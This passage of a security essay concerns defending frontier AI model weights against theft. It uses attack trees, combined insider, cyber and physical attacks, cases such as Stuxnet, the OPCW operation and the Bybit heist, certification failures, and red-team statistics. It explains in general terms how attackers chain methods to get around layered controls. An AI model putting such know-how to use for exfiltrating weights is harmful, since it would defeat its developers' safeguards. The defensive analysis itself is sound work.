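    - Break in and take a machine: impossible, because its disks hold only encrypted files
  - Get the copy out of the building (OR)
    - Send it over the network: impossible, because the outbound limit is too low
    - Recruit an employee to carry out a drive: $1 million
    - Break in and carry out a drive: $3 million

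The hackers can get a readable copy of the weights but can't get it out. The employee and the burglar can each carry out a drive but have no readable copy to put on it. Each attack mode fails on its own no matter how much the adversary spends, so the system meets a requirement that considers each mode separately. But an adversary who combines the hackers with one recruited employee can steal the weights for $5 million, half the budget of an OC4 operation.

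A defender has to block every option under an OR branch but only one step under an AND branch. If this company made its servers twice as hard to hack, the combined attack would cost $9 million, still within the attacker's $10 million budget. If it instead searched people and equipment at the door so well that carrying out a drive cost $7 million by either route, the attack would cost $11 million and exceed the budget, so in this example exit searches are the better place to spend.

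Attack trees are less reliable when one vector makes another cheaper. Suppose a company considers itself safe because hacking in and getting the weights out would cost $12 million without help. If a $2 million bribe buys information that cuts the cost of the hack to $5 million, the total is only $7 million. The tree includes this attack only if somebody added a branch for "hack with inside information", and there are so many such branches that it's easy to leave some out.

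Nobody knows the true prices, so an attack tree is more useful for finding steps that many attacks share than for proving that an attack costs more than B.

### What each control relies on

A company can also look for combined attacks by asking what has to be true for each control to work.

| Control | Works only if | Attack mode that can remove this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | Nobody carries the weights out on a drive | Insider or physical |
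| Guarded room | The guards are honest, and nobody has tampered with the alarm and badge systems | Insider or cyber |
| Two-person control | Nobody has hacked the system that displays and records approvals | Cyber |
| Confidential computing | Nobody has physical access to the chip and its memory | Physical |
| Signed code | The people who review and sign the code are honest | Insider |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | The person using an account is the employee whom the company vetted | Cyber |

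In every row, the danger comes from an attack mode other than the one the control is mainly meant to stop. This is awkward for a company that has separate departments for network, building and personnel security. The network team can test the outbound limit thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the limit depends on a condition that the building team is responsible for.

Defences can also depend on each other in a circle. Confidential computing depends on the guards, who depend on the badge system. The badge system depends on its administrators, and the company uses two-person control to restrain them. Two-person control depends on approval software, which may run on servers that the company protects with confidential computing. Controls can reasonably support each other like this, but an attacker who breaks one can more easily break those that rely on it. A company can find these circles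 by drawing an arrow from each control to the ones it relies on.

Several of RAND's measures for SL4 protect a control against a different attack mode:

- Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait, for example at least 24 hours, between proposal and approval. An attacker who has taken over several employees' computers then can't propose and approve a change overnight.
- Monitoring records go to a place where the hardware prevents anyone from editing them, for example over a one-way link to an isolated network. Hackers can't then erase an accomplice's tracks.
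- Most employees have no way of seeing some of the monitoring systems, so a recruited employee can't tell hackers how to avoid them.
- Guards and digital systems together watch every route to the machines, so that not even two people can reach them without further approval.

These are good measures, and most look fairly cheap. The 24-hour wait slows changes somewhat, but it gives honest colleagues time to notice a change that two hacked accounts have approved.

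### Stuxnet, The Hague and Bybit

In three well-known operations, none of which was a theft of model weights, attackers got round a strong control by changing their approach.

Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and RAND cites two press accounts of how the worm reached them. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that a mole working for Dutch intelligence had helped, and Jon Fingas wrote in 2014 that the worm had entered through hacked suppliers. The operation went on for years and could have used both routes. Most experts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has published an account, so the details come from journalists' sources and analysis of the code.

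Isolation kept out remote hackers at Natanz but not hackers who had help from people or suppliers with access. This is relevant to weight enclaves, which also have no outside connection. But the Natanz attack, Stuxnet, was sabotage, and the attackers only had to get a small program in. Someone stealing weights also has to get a huge file out, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

The operation in The Hague combined hacking with physical presence. Its target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was then investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. According to the Dutch defence ministry, four officers of Russian military intelligence flew in on diplomatic passports in April 2018. They parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Dutch intelligence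 officers stopped them on 13 April, and the government expelled them. According to an American indictment published that October, Russian military intelligence regularly sent a team to work close to the target when remote hacking failed or didn't give enough access.

If a company blocks remote hackers, the same adversary may send people instead. The shielding and the ban on wireless devices in the SL5 draft would help against this particular method.

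The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI (2025) attributes to North Korea. The money was in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, and several people had to approve any transfer out of it. Isolation and approval by more than one person are also two of the main protections that experts recommend for model weights.

NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the attackers altered the web interface Bybit's signers used to manage the wallet, rather than attacking the approval scheme itself. The interface came from an outside supplier, Safe, and worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer and approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

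An early account, CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, called the attack phishing by unknown means and reported that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, had been the last to sign. Within days, investigators concluded that the attackers had apparently compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe's preliminary report agreed and said that the attackers had used the developer's active cloud sessions to get past multi-factor authentication, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*.

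Each signer had a second source of information in the hardware device that holds the keys, but an expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. Staff realised something was wrong only after the money had moved, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that such wallets are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers.

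As far as the public accounts show, nobody broke into a building or bribed anyone. The attackers compromised a supplier and deceived authorised staff, using hacking to defeat a control meant mainly to stop dishonest insiders. Suppose each of three signers has a 10% chance of missing a forged request. If they check it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all look at the same forged page, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the others, so the chance that all three miss it is close to 10%.

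The root key ceremony avoids this problem because Verisign's employee reads the file's fingerprint from the company's own copy, not from the screen in the room. When an AI company exports weights, it could similarly have each approver check the destination on a separate device that runs different software and shows the destination in words a tired person can understand.

### Counting independent layers

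RAND tries to guard against such surprises by asking for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers count as independent if each is "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". The number rises because stronger attackers are likely to find zero-days and unexpected methods faster. Reviewers have to test each layer by itself and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security, even if the others would have stopped the attack.

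Few of the controls in the table above would count as a layer under this definition. Confidential computing, for example, doesn't remain secure if the guards let an attacker in with tools. A limit on outbound data and a search for drives at the door protect the weights only when both work, so together they make one layer. RAND doesn't list its eight layers. A company that applies the definition strictly may struggle to find four, even if it has bought eight or more security products.

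Eight mediocre layers of defence could apparently give a company excellent security if they fail independently. If each layer fails 30% of the time, the chance that all eight fail together is 0.3^8, or about 7 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats every layer at once. That cause occurs 3% of the time (a tenth of 30%), so the chance that all eight layers fail is at least 3%. This is more than 450 times the chance if the layers failed independently, even though each layer still fails 30% of the time.

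| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 3.0% |

When layers share a cause of failure, going from four layers to eight reduces the risk by only about a sixth. Keeping four layers and halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the risk by about 40%, to 2.2%. A company that already has several layers should therefore usually look for what they have in common before adding another.

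Security layers can share many causes of failure. For example, they may all trust the same login system. RAND recommends a single sign-on system even at SL1, because fewer ways to log in means fewer ways to attack. That is good advice for a company with one or two layers, but at SL5 an attacker with one stolen identity could use the same system to get through several layers. Other common causes are a shared supplier, an administrator who can change every layer's settings, and a design team that made the same wrong assumption in every layer.

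NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint recommends using different technologies to protect against failures that would hit identical ones together, including those caused by supply chain attacks. NIST also warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues strictly require different suppliers only for the encrypted links between buildings, which seems sensible for version 0.1 but is far from eight independent layers.

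The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets one try at each layer. If he can make five independent attempts on each without anyone noticing, and keeps any access he gains, his chance of getting through a given layer rises from 30% to 83%, and his chance of getting through all eight is 23%, even if the layers have no shared cause of failure. The layers provide the calculated protection only if someone notices a failed attempt and removes the attacker before he tries again.

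### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination is not a practical way for a company to meet the joint requirement. The 38 vectors form 703 pairs and 8,436 triples. If each test took a week, a skilled team would need 13.5 years for the pairs and 162 years for the triples. The company would change its staff and software in that time, so the results for the first pairs would be out of date long before the team finished.

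Many pairs make no sense, such as a military takeover combined with password cracking, and a sensible team would skip them. But having specialists test each of the nine categories in depth wouldn't reduce the work much, since 635 of the 703 pairs combine vectors from different categories. The list of vectors also isn't fixed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for research know-how, which form 946 pairs and 13,244 triples, and an attacker may use a vector that no one has listed.

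The alternative is to cap how much an attacker can steal, whatever route they take. The company assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside the enclave, through some combination of attacks it didn't foresee, and asks how much they could get out. Thiergart and colleagues use the hardware limit on outgoing data as this cap.

Limits on outgoing data work only if the company caps every exit. The total loss is the sum of what leaves through network connections, approved discs, equipment sent for repair or disposal, objects people carry, stray signals, and authorised copies of the whole model. The company therefore has six questions to answer instead of thousands, and can answer each with a figure in gigabytes per month.

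Objects that people carry are probably the hardest to control. With 16-fold compression, a one-terabyte model shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. That is more than the 50 gigabytes that RAND allows out of an SL5 network each month. RAND also says that any storage device used to take information out of such a network should hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for this model, so a thief limited to those devices would need seven. This rule helps a lot against the misuse of approved transfers but does nothing about an unapproved card, so the cap holds only if searches at the door find such cards. RAND expects that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

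Authorised copies, such as those sent between enclaves on encrypted media, can't have a low cap, because their purpose is to move the whole model. From SL3 upwards, RAND suggests that only 20 people should be able to make copies, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each one. A combined attack could still succeed, for example if a bribed courier works with a hacker who has the key. But the company now has to defend against combinations in only one rare procedure. If eight vectors could be used against it, they form 28 pairs and 56 triples, which a red team could test in under two years.

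Capping the loss doesn't help against sabotage or the theft of short secrets, and a busy public service can't set the cap low enough. For a model that only staff use, though, a cap seems the most convincing approach to the joint requirement, because it depends least on guessing what the attacker will do.

### What combining costs the attacker

A serious objection is that combining attack modes also makes the operation harder for the attacker, who needs more specialists, has to coordinate them, and risks discovery at every step. If each of three steps carries an independent 20% chance of discovery, the operation has a 49% chance of being discovered. A defence that forces an attacker to combine modes has therefore already made the attack much harder, and most attackers would look for an easier target.

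The failed operation in The Hague supports this. A hacker in Moscow risks very little if an attempt fails, but the officers in the car lost their equipment and their anonymity. According to the Dutch authorities, one of the officers' laptops contained traces of earlier trips, including one to Lausanne at the time of an anti-doping conference, so the failure exposed other operations. RAND notes a similar risk in hacking, because an attacker who uses a valuable software flaw may reveal it and be unable to use it again.

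The objection is strongest for criminals. A syndicate of ten hackers would have to find someone who can recruit employees or get into a guarded building, and its members could go to prison. It is weaker for states. If each extra team of specialists costs $5 million, three teams cost $15 million, which is too much for an OC4 operation but only 1.5% of what an OC5 operation can spend. State officers may also avoid prison, as the officers in The Hague did when they went home on diplomatic passports.

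Combining modes can also make an attacker less likely to be discovered. As an invented example, suppose hackers working alone have a 20% chance of discovery, which might fall to 5% if an insider tells them which alarms to avoid. Even if recruiting the insider carries its own 10% risk of discovery, the overall chance is 14.5%. The effect is plausible, and it is a good reason to hide some alarms from the staff.

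Defenders therefore can't count on the extra steps in a combined attack to expose a leading state. At Bybit, the attackers had to compromise a supplier, alter its software and deceive several signers, and nobody at the exchange noticed until the money was gone. Defenders have to make each step likely to raise an alarm that the attacker's other specialists can't silence.

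## Whether certification shows real resistance

An auditor can make three different claims about a company's defences. For a device that limits the data leaving a weight enclave, the auditor might confirm that the company has installed it, that it holds traffic to 50 gigabytes a month even when an engineer tries to change the setting, or that a capable attacker would fail to steal the weights. The first two claims are about conformance, because the auditor compares the system with written requirements. The third is about resistance, which depends on the attacker as well as the system.

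A system can meet a certification standard and still fail to stop an attacker. For example, a technician may walk out with a drive even though the certified device works perfectly. Most certificates cover only whether the controls exist and work, but people who rely on certificates usually want to know whether an attacker would fail.

### How Common Criteria rates attacks

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as routers, operating systems and smart cards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel, a former evaluator at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* (2026) that the vendor writes down its security claims, an accredited laboratory tests the product against them, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. The certificate applies to one version of the product in one configuration. It covers only the parts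 that the vendor chose to include, so a buyer could rely on features that no evaluator examined.

The standard goes beyond conformance in one respect, because the laboratory also has to look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Evaluators score each attack they find by what it would demand of an attacker. The general version of the scoring has five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 7 for two months, 19 for more than six months |
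| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds |

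An attack that scores below 10 is within reach of an attacker with "basic" potential. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24). A product earns the top rating only if every attack the laboratory can find scores 25 or more. Smart cards and similar chips have their own, more detailed version of the table.

An attack scores 24, just inside the "high" band, if it takes an expert (6) two months (7) and requires restricted documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). If the expert then publishes the method, a proficient attacker (3) might repeat it within a week (1) using public information (0). With the same access and equipment, the attack now scores 12, and a much weaker attacker can use it even though the product has not changed.

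The scale also stops well below the capability of a state attacker. More than six months of work (19) by experts in several fields (8) already adds up to 27 points, before counting any equipment or inside knowledge. An OC4 operation on RAND's scale has a hundred people and a year, so even the best Common Criteria certificate doesn't show resistance to one. Many certificates cover only much weaker attacks. Under the product-category rules that the United States now uses, Patel writes, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and tests the ones that might apply, assuming only a basic attacker.

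### Certified systems that failed

In 2017 researchers announced a flaw called ROCA in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind it, and Infineon's software chose primes with a pattern that made them feasible to work out. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) put the worst case for a 2048-bit key at less than 100 years of work for one processor core. An attacker with 1,000 cores would need about five weeks. The flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. According to the discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, it had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

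The certificates also did little to help people find out whether they were affected. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a memo sent to EU governments in June 2017 that named two vulnerable products, but not the maker of the chip inside them. Estonia learned only in September, shortly before an election with online voting, that its identity cards had the same problem. Anyone who followed the cross-references between certificates would have found more than a hundred related products, but not the Estonian card, which used the same software on a different certified chip.

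In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab reported EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's software. He found that the time a chip took to complete one step of a signature depended slightly on a secret number. With about €11,000 of equipment and a few minutes' access to the opened device, he could record its electromagnetic signals and later calculate the key. The flaw affected the widely used YubiKey 5 login devices. By Roche's account, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

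If each of those 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2%. Either each evaluation's chance of finding it was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is quite likely, because laboratories follow the same methods and often build on earlier results for the same component. If so, the later evaluations add little evidence beyond the first.

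DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited it against a European standard for such companies. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to spy on around 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that the critical servers stood in a room shielded against stray radio signals, but could be reached over the office's management network and all accepted the same username and password. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

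DigiNotar is the most relevant of these cases to an AI company, because the standard covered a whole organisation and the attacker had to get through several layers of defence. DigiNotar's physical protection was excellent but did nothing to stop the attacker.

To estimate how often certification fails beyond the famous cases, Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. But they could match only 684 products to any entry in the database, and about half of those had a vulnerability. They also left smart cards out of most of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws in the database, so the 7% is a minimum.

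About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, as one would expect when certification evaluates a product at a single point in time. The other 41% were already public. Some of these may have been matched wrongly, since the matching was correct in 89% of the cases the researchers checked, but false matches would explain only a fraction of the 41%. In one case, three flaws were public before certification, and the vendor fixed them three years after it.

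### The case against fixed lists

Critics of certification argue that a pass is weak evidence that a real attacker would fail. Their reasons are that the list of requirements is finite and often public, attackers adapt, evaluators test the items one at a time, and the company under test pays the tester.

A public list helps attackers by letting them skip the methods it covers, but finding another method takes time and money. Many criminals never look for one and instead use known flaws that a company with up-to-date software would already have fixed. A list can also include measures that work regardless of how the thief got in, such as a cap on outgoing data.

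Attackers' adaptation is a problem mainly for old certificates. Patel points out that when the vendor of a certified product issues a security patch, the operator must either install it and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version with a flaw that is now public. A standards body can respond by revising the list often and letting certificates lapse sooner. The faster attackers improve, the more often the list needs revising, and AI systems that find software flaws are likely to shorten the useful life of any list.

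The most serious weakness is that items are tested one at a time. Patel points out that evaluators of network products check each encryption option and each policy separately, but that no prescribed test covers combinations of the two, such as a device resuming an old connection after its certificate has been revoked. Combined attacks on weights pose the same problem on a larger scale, because there are too many to list. A standard can partly address this by also requiring someone to try to get the weights out by any route, which tests many controls together.

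The complaint about money is well founded, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and also decides what it examines. *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that some vendors responded to a newly found vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing it and seeking a new certificate. Janovsky and colleagues found several updates that dismissed a vulnerability as outside the scope and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

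But this is an objection to how companies buy tests, and it applies just as much to a red team that wants to be hired again. A fixed list may even reduce the problem. If a standard requires a laboratory to try twelve encryption options, a lenient tester cannot easily try only nine. Leniency is much easier in an open-ended search for flaws, where nobody can say exactly how hard the tester should have looked. Patel thinks commercial pressure affects this part of the evaluation most.

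The critics' premises are largely true, but they show only that a pass is not enough to establish resistance, not that it is worthless. A failed item can be very informative. If a company can't list the people who are able to read its weights, assessors can conclude that it is vulnerable to spies without staging an attack.

### Evidence that lists help

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme requires organisations to have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control of user accounts, and defences against malicious software. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and a higher version adds technical tests. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

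Organisations that seek a certificate probably differ from those that don't. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and the certificate itself has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful, against 30% of the others, then 1.4% of certified firms and 3.8% of uncertified firms will claim. The certified group's claim rate is 63% lower only because more of its firms are careful.

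For this to explain the whole 92%, uncertified firms would have to be more than twelve times as likely as certified ones to claim for reasons unrelated to the controls. That seems like a lot, so I guess the scheme does prevent some attacks, perhaps many. A fairer test would offer free certification to a random half of the firms that applied and compare the two halves. The figure also covers only attacks for which ordinary firms claim on insurance, such as ransomware, so it isn't evidence about whether certified firms could resist a state that steals a file and leaves everything running.

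Common Criteria offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Janovsky and colleagues used rank correlations to check whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and -1 means stricter products always do better. The overall assurance level had a correlation of -0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities, too small to distinguish from zero, and -0.28 with their average severity. For the strictness of vulnerability analysis, the correlations were -0.08 and -0.34.

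So stricter certification is associated with less severe flaws, but only slightly fewer of them. It isn't clear that certification causes the difference, since vendors who pay for a strict evaluation may write better software anyway, and they may sell different kinds of products. The number of flaws can also matter as much as their average severity, because a thief needs only one way in.

### Mock assaults on nuclear sites

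The obvious alternative to checking a list is to attack the system and see what happens. American nuclear plants have long been tested this way. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack force with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to cause a release of radiation, while the plant's guards try to stop it. A 2005 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold such an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

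The exercises of the 1990s exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants, even though the plants had approved security plans and knew in advance when the attackers would come. Inspectors with checklists had visited the same plants, so the results are a good argument for adversarial testing.

Another problem with the exercises was that the nuclear industry chose its own testers. In 2004 its trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so in many exercises it would be attacking its own staff. Congress's auditors pointed to the apparent conflict of interest.

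At Y-12, a government site in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, guards took part in four mock attacks in June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would clearly lose two of them. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. Guards also told investigators about cheating over almost two decades. They said they had sometimes learned in advance which building or wall the attackers would choose, or had tampered with the laser equipment so that it would not register hits.

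A second source of information exposed the problem. If the manager had seen only the four wins, he would have had every reason to be pleased. An AI company can easily run a similar check by writing down, before a test, how it expects each attack to go. A result much better than the forecast deserves as much investigation as a bad one.

On 28 July 2012, real intruders reached the building at Y-12 that holds the uranium. Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists cut through several fences at night, painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall. The inspector general found that guards responded slowly because they were used to false alarms, that cameras which should have shown the intruders had been broken for months, and that one officer mistook the hammering for maintenance work.

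The three activists would score close to the bottom on any measure of attack potential. The guards had trained to fight commandos but failed to stop activists with bolt cutters, largely because of broken cameras and routine neglect. A scheduled exercise is bad at finding such problems, since guards who know that attackers are coming don't ignore alarms. An inspection with a checklist should find a broken camera. The best reason for a company to use both methods is that they catch different failures.

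### What thirty failed attacks can show

Suppose a red team attacks a company's weight enclave 30 times and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 - p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the attackers' success rate is below about 10%.

| Attacks, all failed | Success rate is below (95% confidence) |
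|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These guarantees are weaker than they may appear, because a real adversary can try more than once. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 300 failed attacks, and no company could run that many at full scale against a live system.

The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty attacks by the same team in the same month are closer to one long attack, because the team has the same skills and blind spots each time. The evaluators who missed EUCLEAK about 80 times also seem not to have made independent attempts. Five teams with six attempts each would be better evidence than one team with thirty.

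Most importantly, the 10% is the testers' success rate. If a state could break into a system half the time but a hired team only 1% of the time, the team would have a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row, so the system would probably pass.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is an even chance that the enclave is strong, meaning that the testers always fail. If the testers would succeed in 1% of attempts against a weak enclave, 30 failures raise the outsider's confidence that it is strong only from 50% to 57%. If they would succeed in 20% of attempts, the same 30 failures raise it to 99.9%. How much the failures show therefore depends on how likely the testers are to break into a weak enclave. The company can estimate this by planting a few weaknesses and counting how many the team discovers, though the team may be worse at finding weaknesses that nobody planted.

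Hired testers can't do everything a state can. They have weeks instead of years, they won't threaten an engineer's family or spend three years getting one of their own people hired, and no company could give them OC5's billion dollars. The best remedy is to start the test by giving them what they can't lawfully or affordably get, such as control of an administrator's account, a real employee who has agreed to act as a malicious insider, and full plans of the building. If they still can't get the weights out, the result is some evidence of how a state that had gained the same advantages by other means would fare.

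Adversarial testing won't cover a state that has an advantage the company didn't think to give the testers, such as a backdoor in the AI chips. The testing was supposed to avoid relying on a list, but it still has a version of that problem because somebody has to decide which advantages to give the testers.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a hired team gets the weights out while staying within its budget and the rules, a better-equipped adversary could almost certainly do the same. Companies should value red teams chiefly for the weaknesses they find, and treat a clean result with some caution.

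### What AI companies have to show

RAND's benchmarks include both kinds of evidence. RAND asks for internal reviews at SL1 and mandatory external ones at SL2. From SL3, testers also try to get into the buildings. At SL4, people and automated tools must try to extract the weights, the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. SL5 adds a proactive search for zero-days. RAND says the benchmarks are not a compliance regime, and a company that treated them as one could formally meet the red-team requirement without giving the team a realistic chance of succeeding.

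The newer SL3 framework from RAND is easier to audit, because government auditors already use the catalogue behind its 262 controls. An auditor could usefully report how many are in place, but a developer with 261 of them could still have its weights stolen if the missing control is the one that stops employees from copying the weights to a laptop.

Governments have so far mostly asked developers to describe their security. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the code has to name the kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. The code also mentions outside security reviews and red-teaming as ways to check the defences.

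METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows what a company's policy under the code might look like in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The example includes encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored access by staff, and measures against insider threats. These security duties apply only to models at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. Independent evaluators get access to the company's most capable model versions, but they assess the risks from the model, not whether somebody could steal it.

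One of the example's risk tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to meet the goal of RAND's SL3, which is to stop most malicious attackers. Claiming to meet that goal is therefore a claim about resistance, not about having installed a list of measures. But METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers, so another company could choose a lower level.

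California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor for weight security or reach any particular security level. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it claims a control it doesn't have, but not if it truthfully describes weak security.

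The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 goes further on paper, because it covers an external auditor as well as internal controls and a board committee, according to Associated Press. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. How much it improves weight security will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who only confirms that a company follows its own policies would add little where those policies are weak. If the companies let the auditor test their defences against a stated class of attacker, the accord could do more than either SB 53 or the code.

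None of these three arrangements requires an outsider to show that a capable attacker would fail, which is understandable because that is hard to show. A developer's compliance with them therefore shows only that it has a policy and perhaps that it follows the policy.

### What a stronger certificate would contain

Patel observes that an evaluation ends with detailed knowledge of which parts the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it barely touched, but that the buyer sees a single word, "certified". A better certificate for model weights would keep more of that detail. It might read roughly like this invented example:

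- It covers every copy of one named model at two named sites. It does not cover copies at cloud providers.
- It is meant to stop OC3 attackers, including a syndicate that has an employee's help.
- The auditor inspected all 262 controls and found 255 in place. The seven missing ones appear in an annex, with reasons.
- Five teams of ten people each had three months. They could combine hacking, entry to buildings and a cooperating insider. Each team started with control of one employee's computer.
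- No team removed more than 20 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model. One team went unnoticed for 40 days.
- Nobody tested bribery of real staff or tampering with chips during manufacture.
- It lapses after a year, or at once if the company adds a site, changes the system that limits outgoing data, or gives more than 30 people access to the weights.

The red-teaming would take 150 person-months, or 12.5 person-years. At $400,000 a year per tester, it would cost $5 million. That is a lot for a security test but only 2.5% of the cost of a $200 million training run, and the protection would extend to later models on the same machines.

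The expiry rule follows a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that every audit finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change quickly. For single products, Patel similarly suggests a command that lets an administrator check whether a device is still in its certified configuration. The servers in a weight enclave could report this continuously. Such reporting would also have caught Y-12's broken cameras if the cameras had been part of the system.

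Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate the audit instead of the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. The levels are a useful addition to RAND's scale because a company's own claim to meet SL3 is very different from an auditor's independent finding that it does.

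To reduce the influence of money, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. An independent body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They say that alternatives to having the company pay its auditor directly need urgent study. A simple one would be for all developers to pay into a common fund and for the supervisory body to assign auditors and pay them from it, so that an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the company.

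People who design such tests can also have a financial stake in them. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both red-teaming and auditing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The experts' ranking may well be right, but it would be wise for people without such a stake to write the specifications.

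A detailed certificate would also help attackers, for example by revealing that a team went unnoticed for 40 days. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary. The summary could still help outsiders judge the result, without showing attackers where to begin, by stating the class of attacker, the number of attempts, the kinds of attack that nobody tested and who paid.

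Such a certificate seems achievable for SL3, since a company can hire ten skilled people for several months, which is roughly what an OC3 attacker has. An SL4 certificate would need testers with a state's experience and perhaps some of its tools, which in practice means government help. No test could imitate an OC5 operation, so an SL5 certificate would have to rest mainly on the design, with separate tests of the few limits that must hold whatever the attacker does, such as how much data can physically leave the building.
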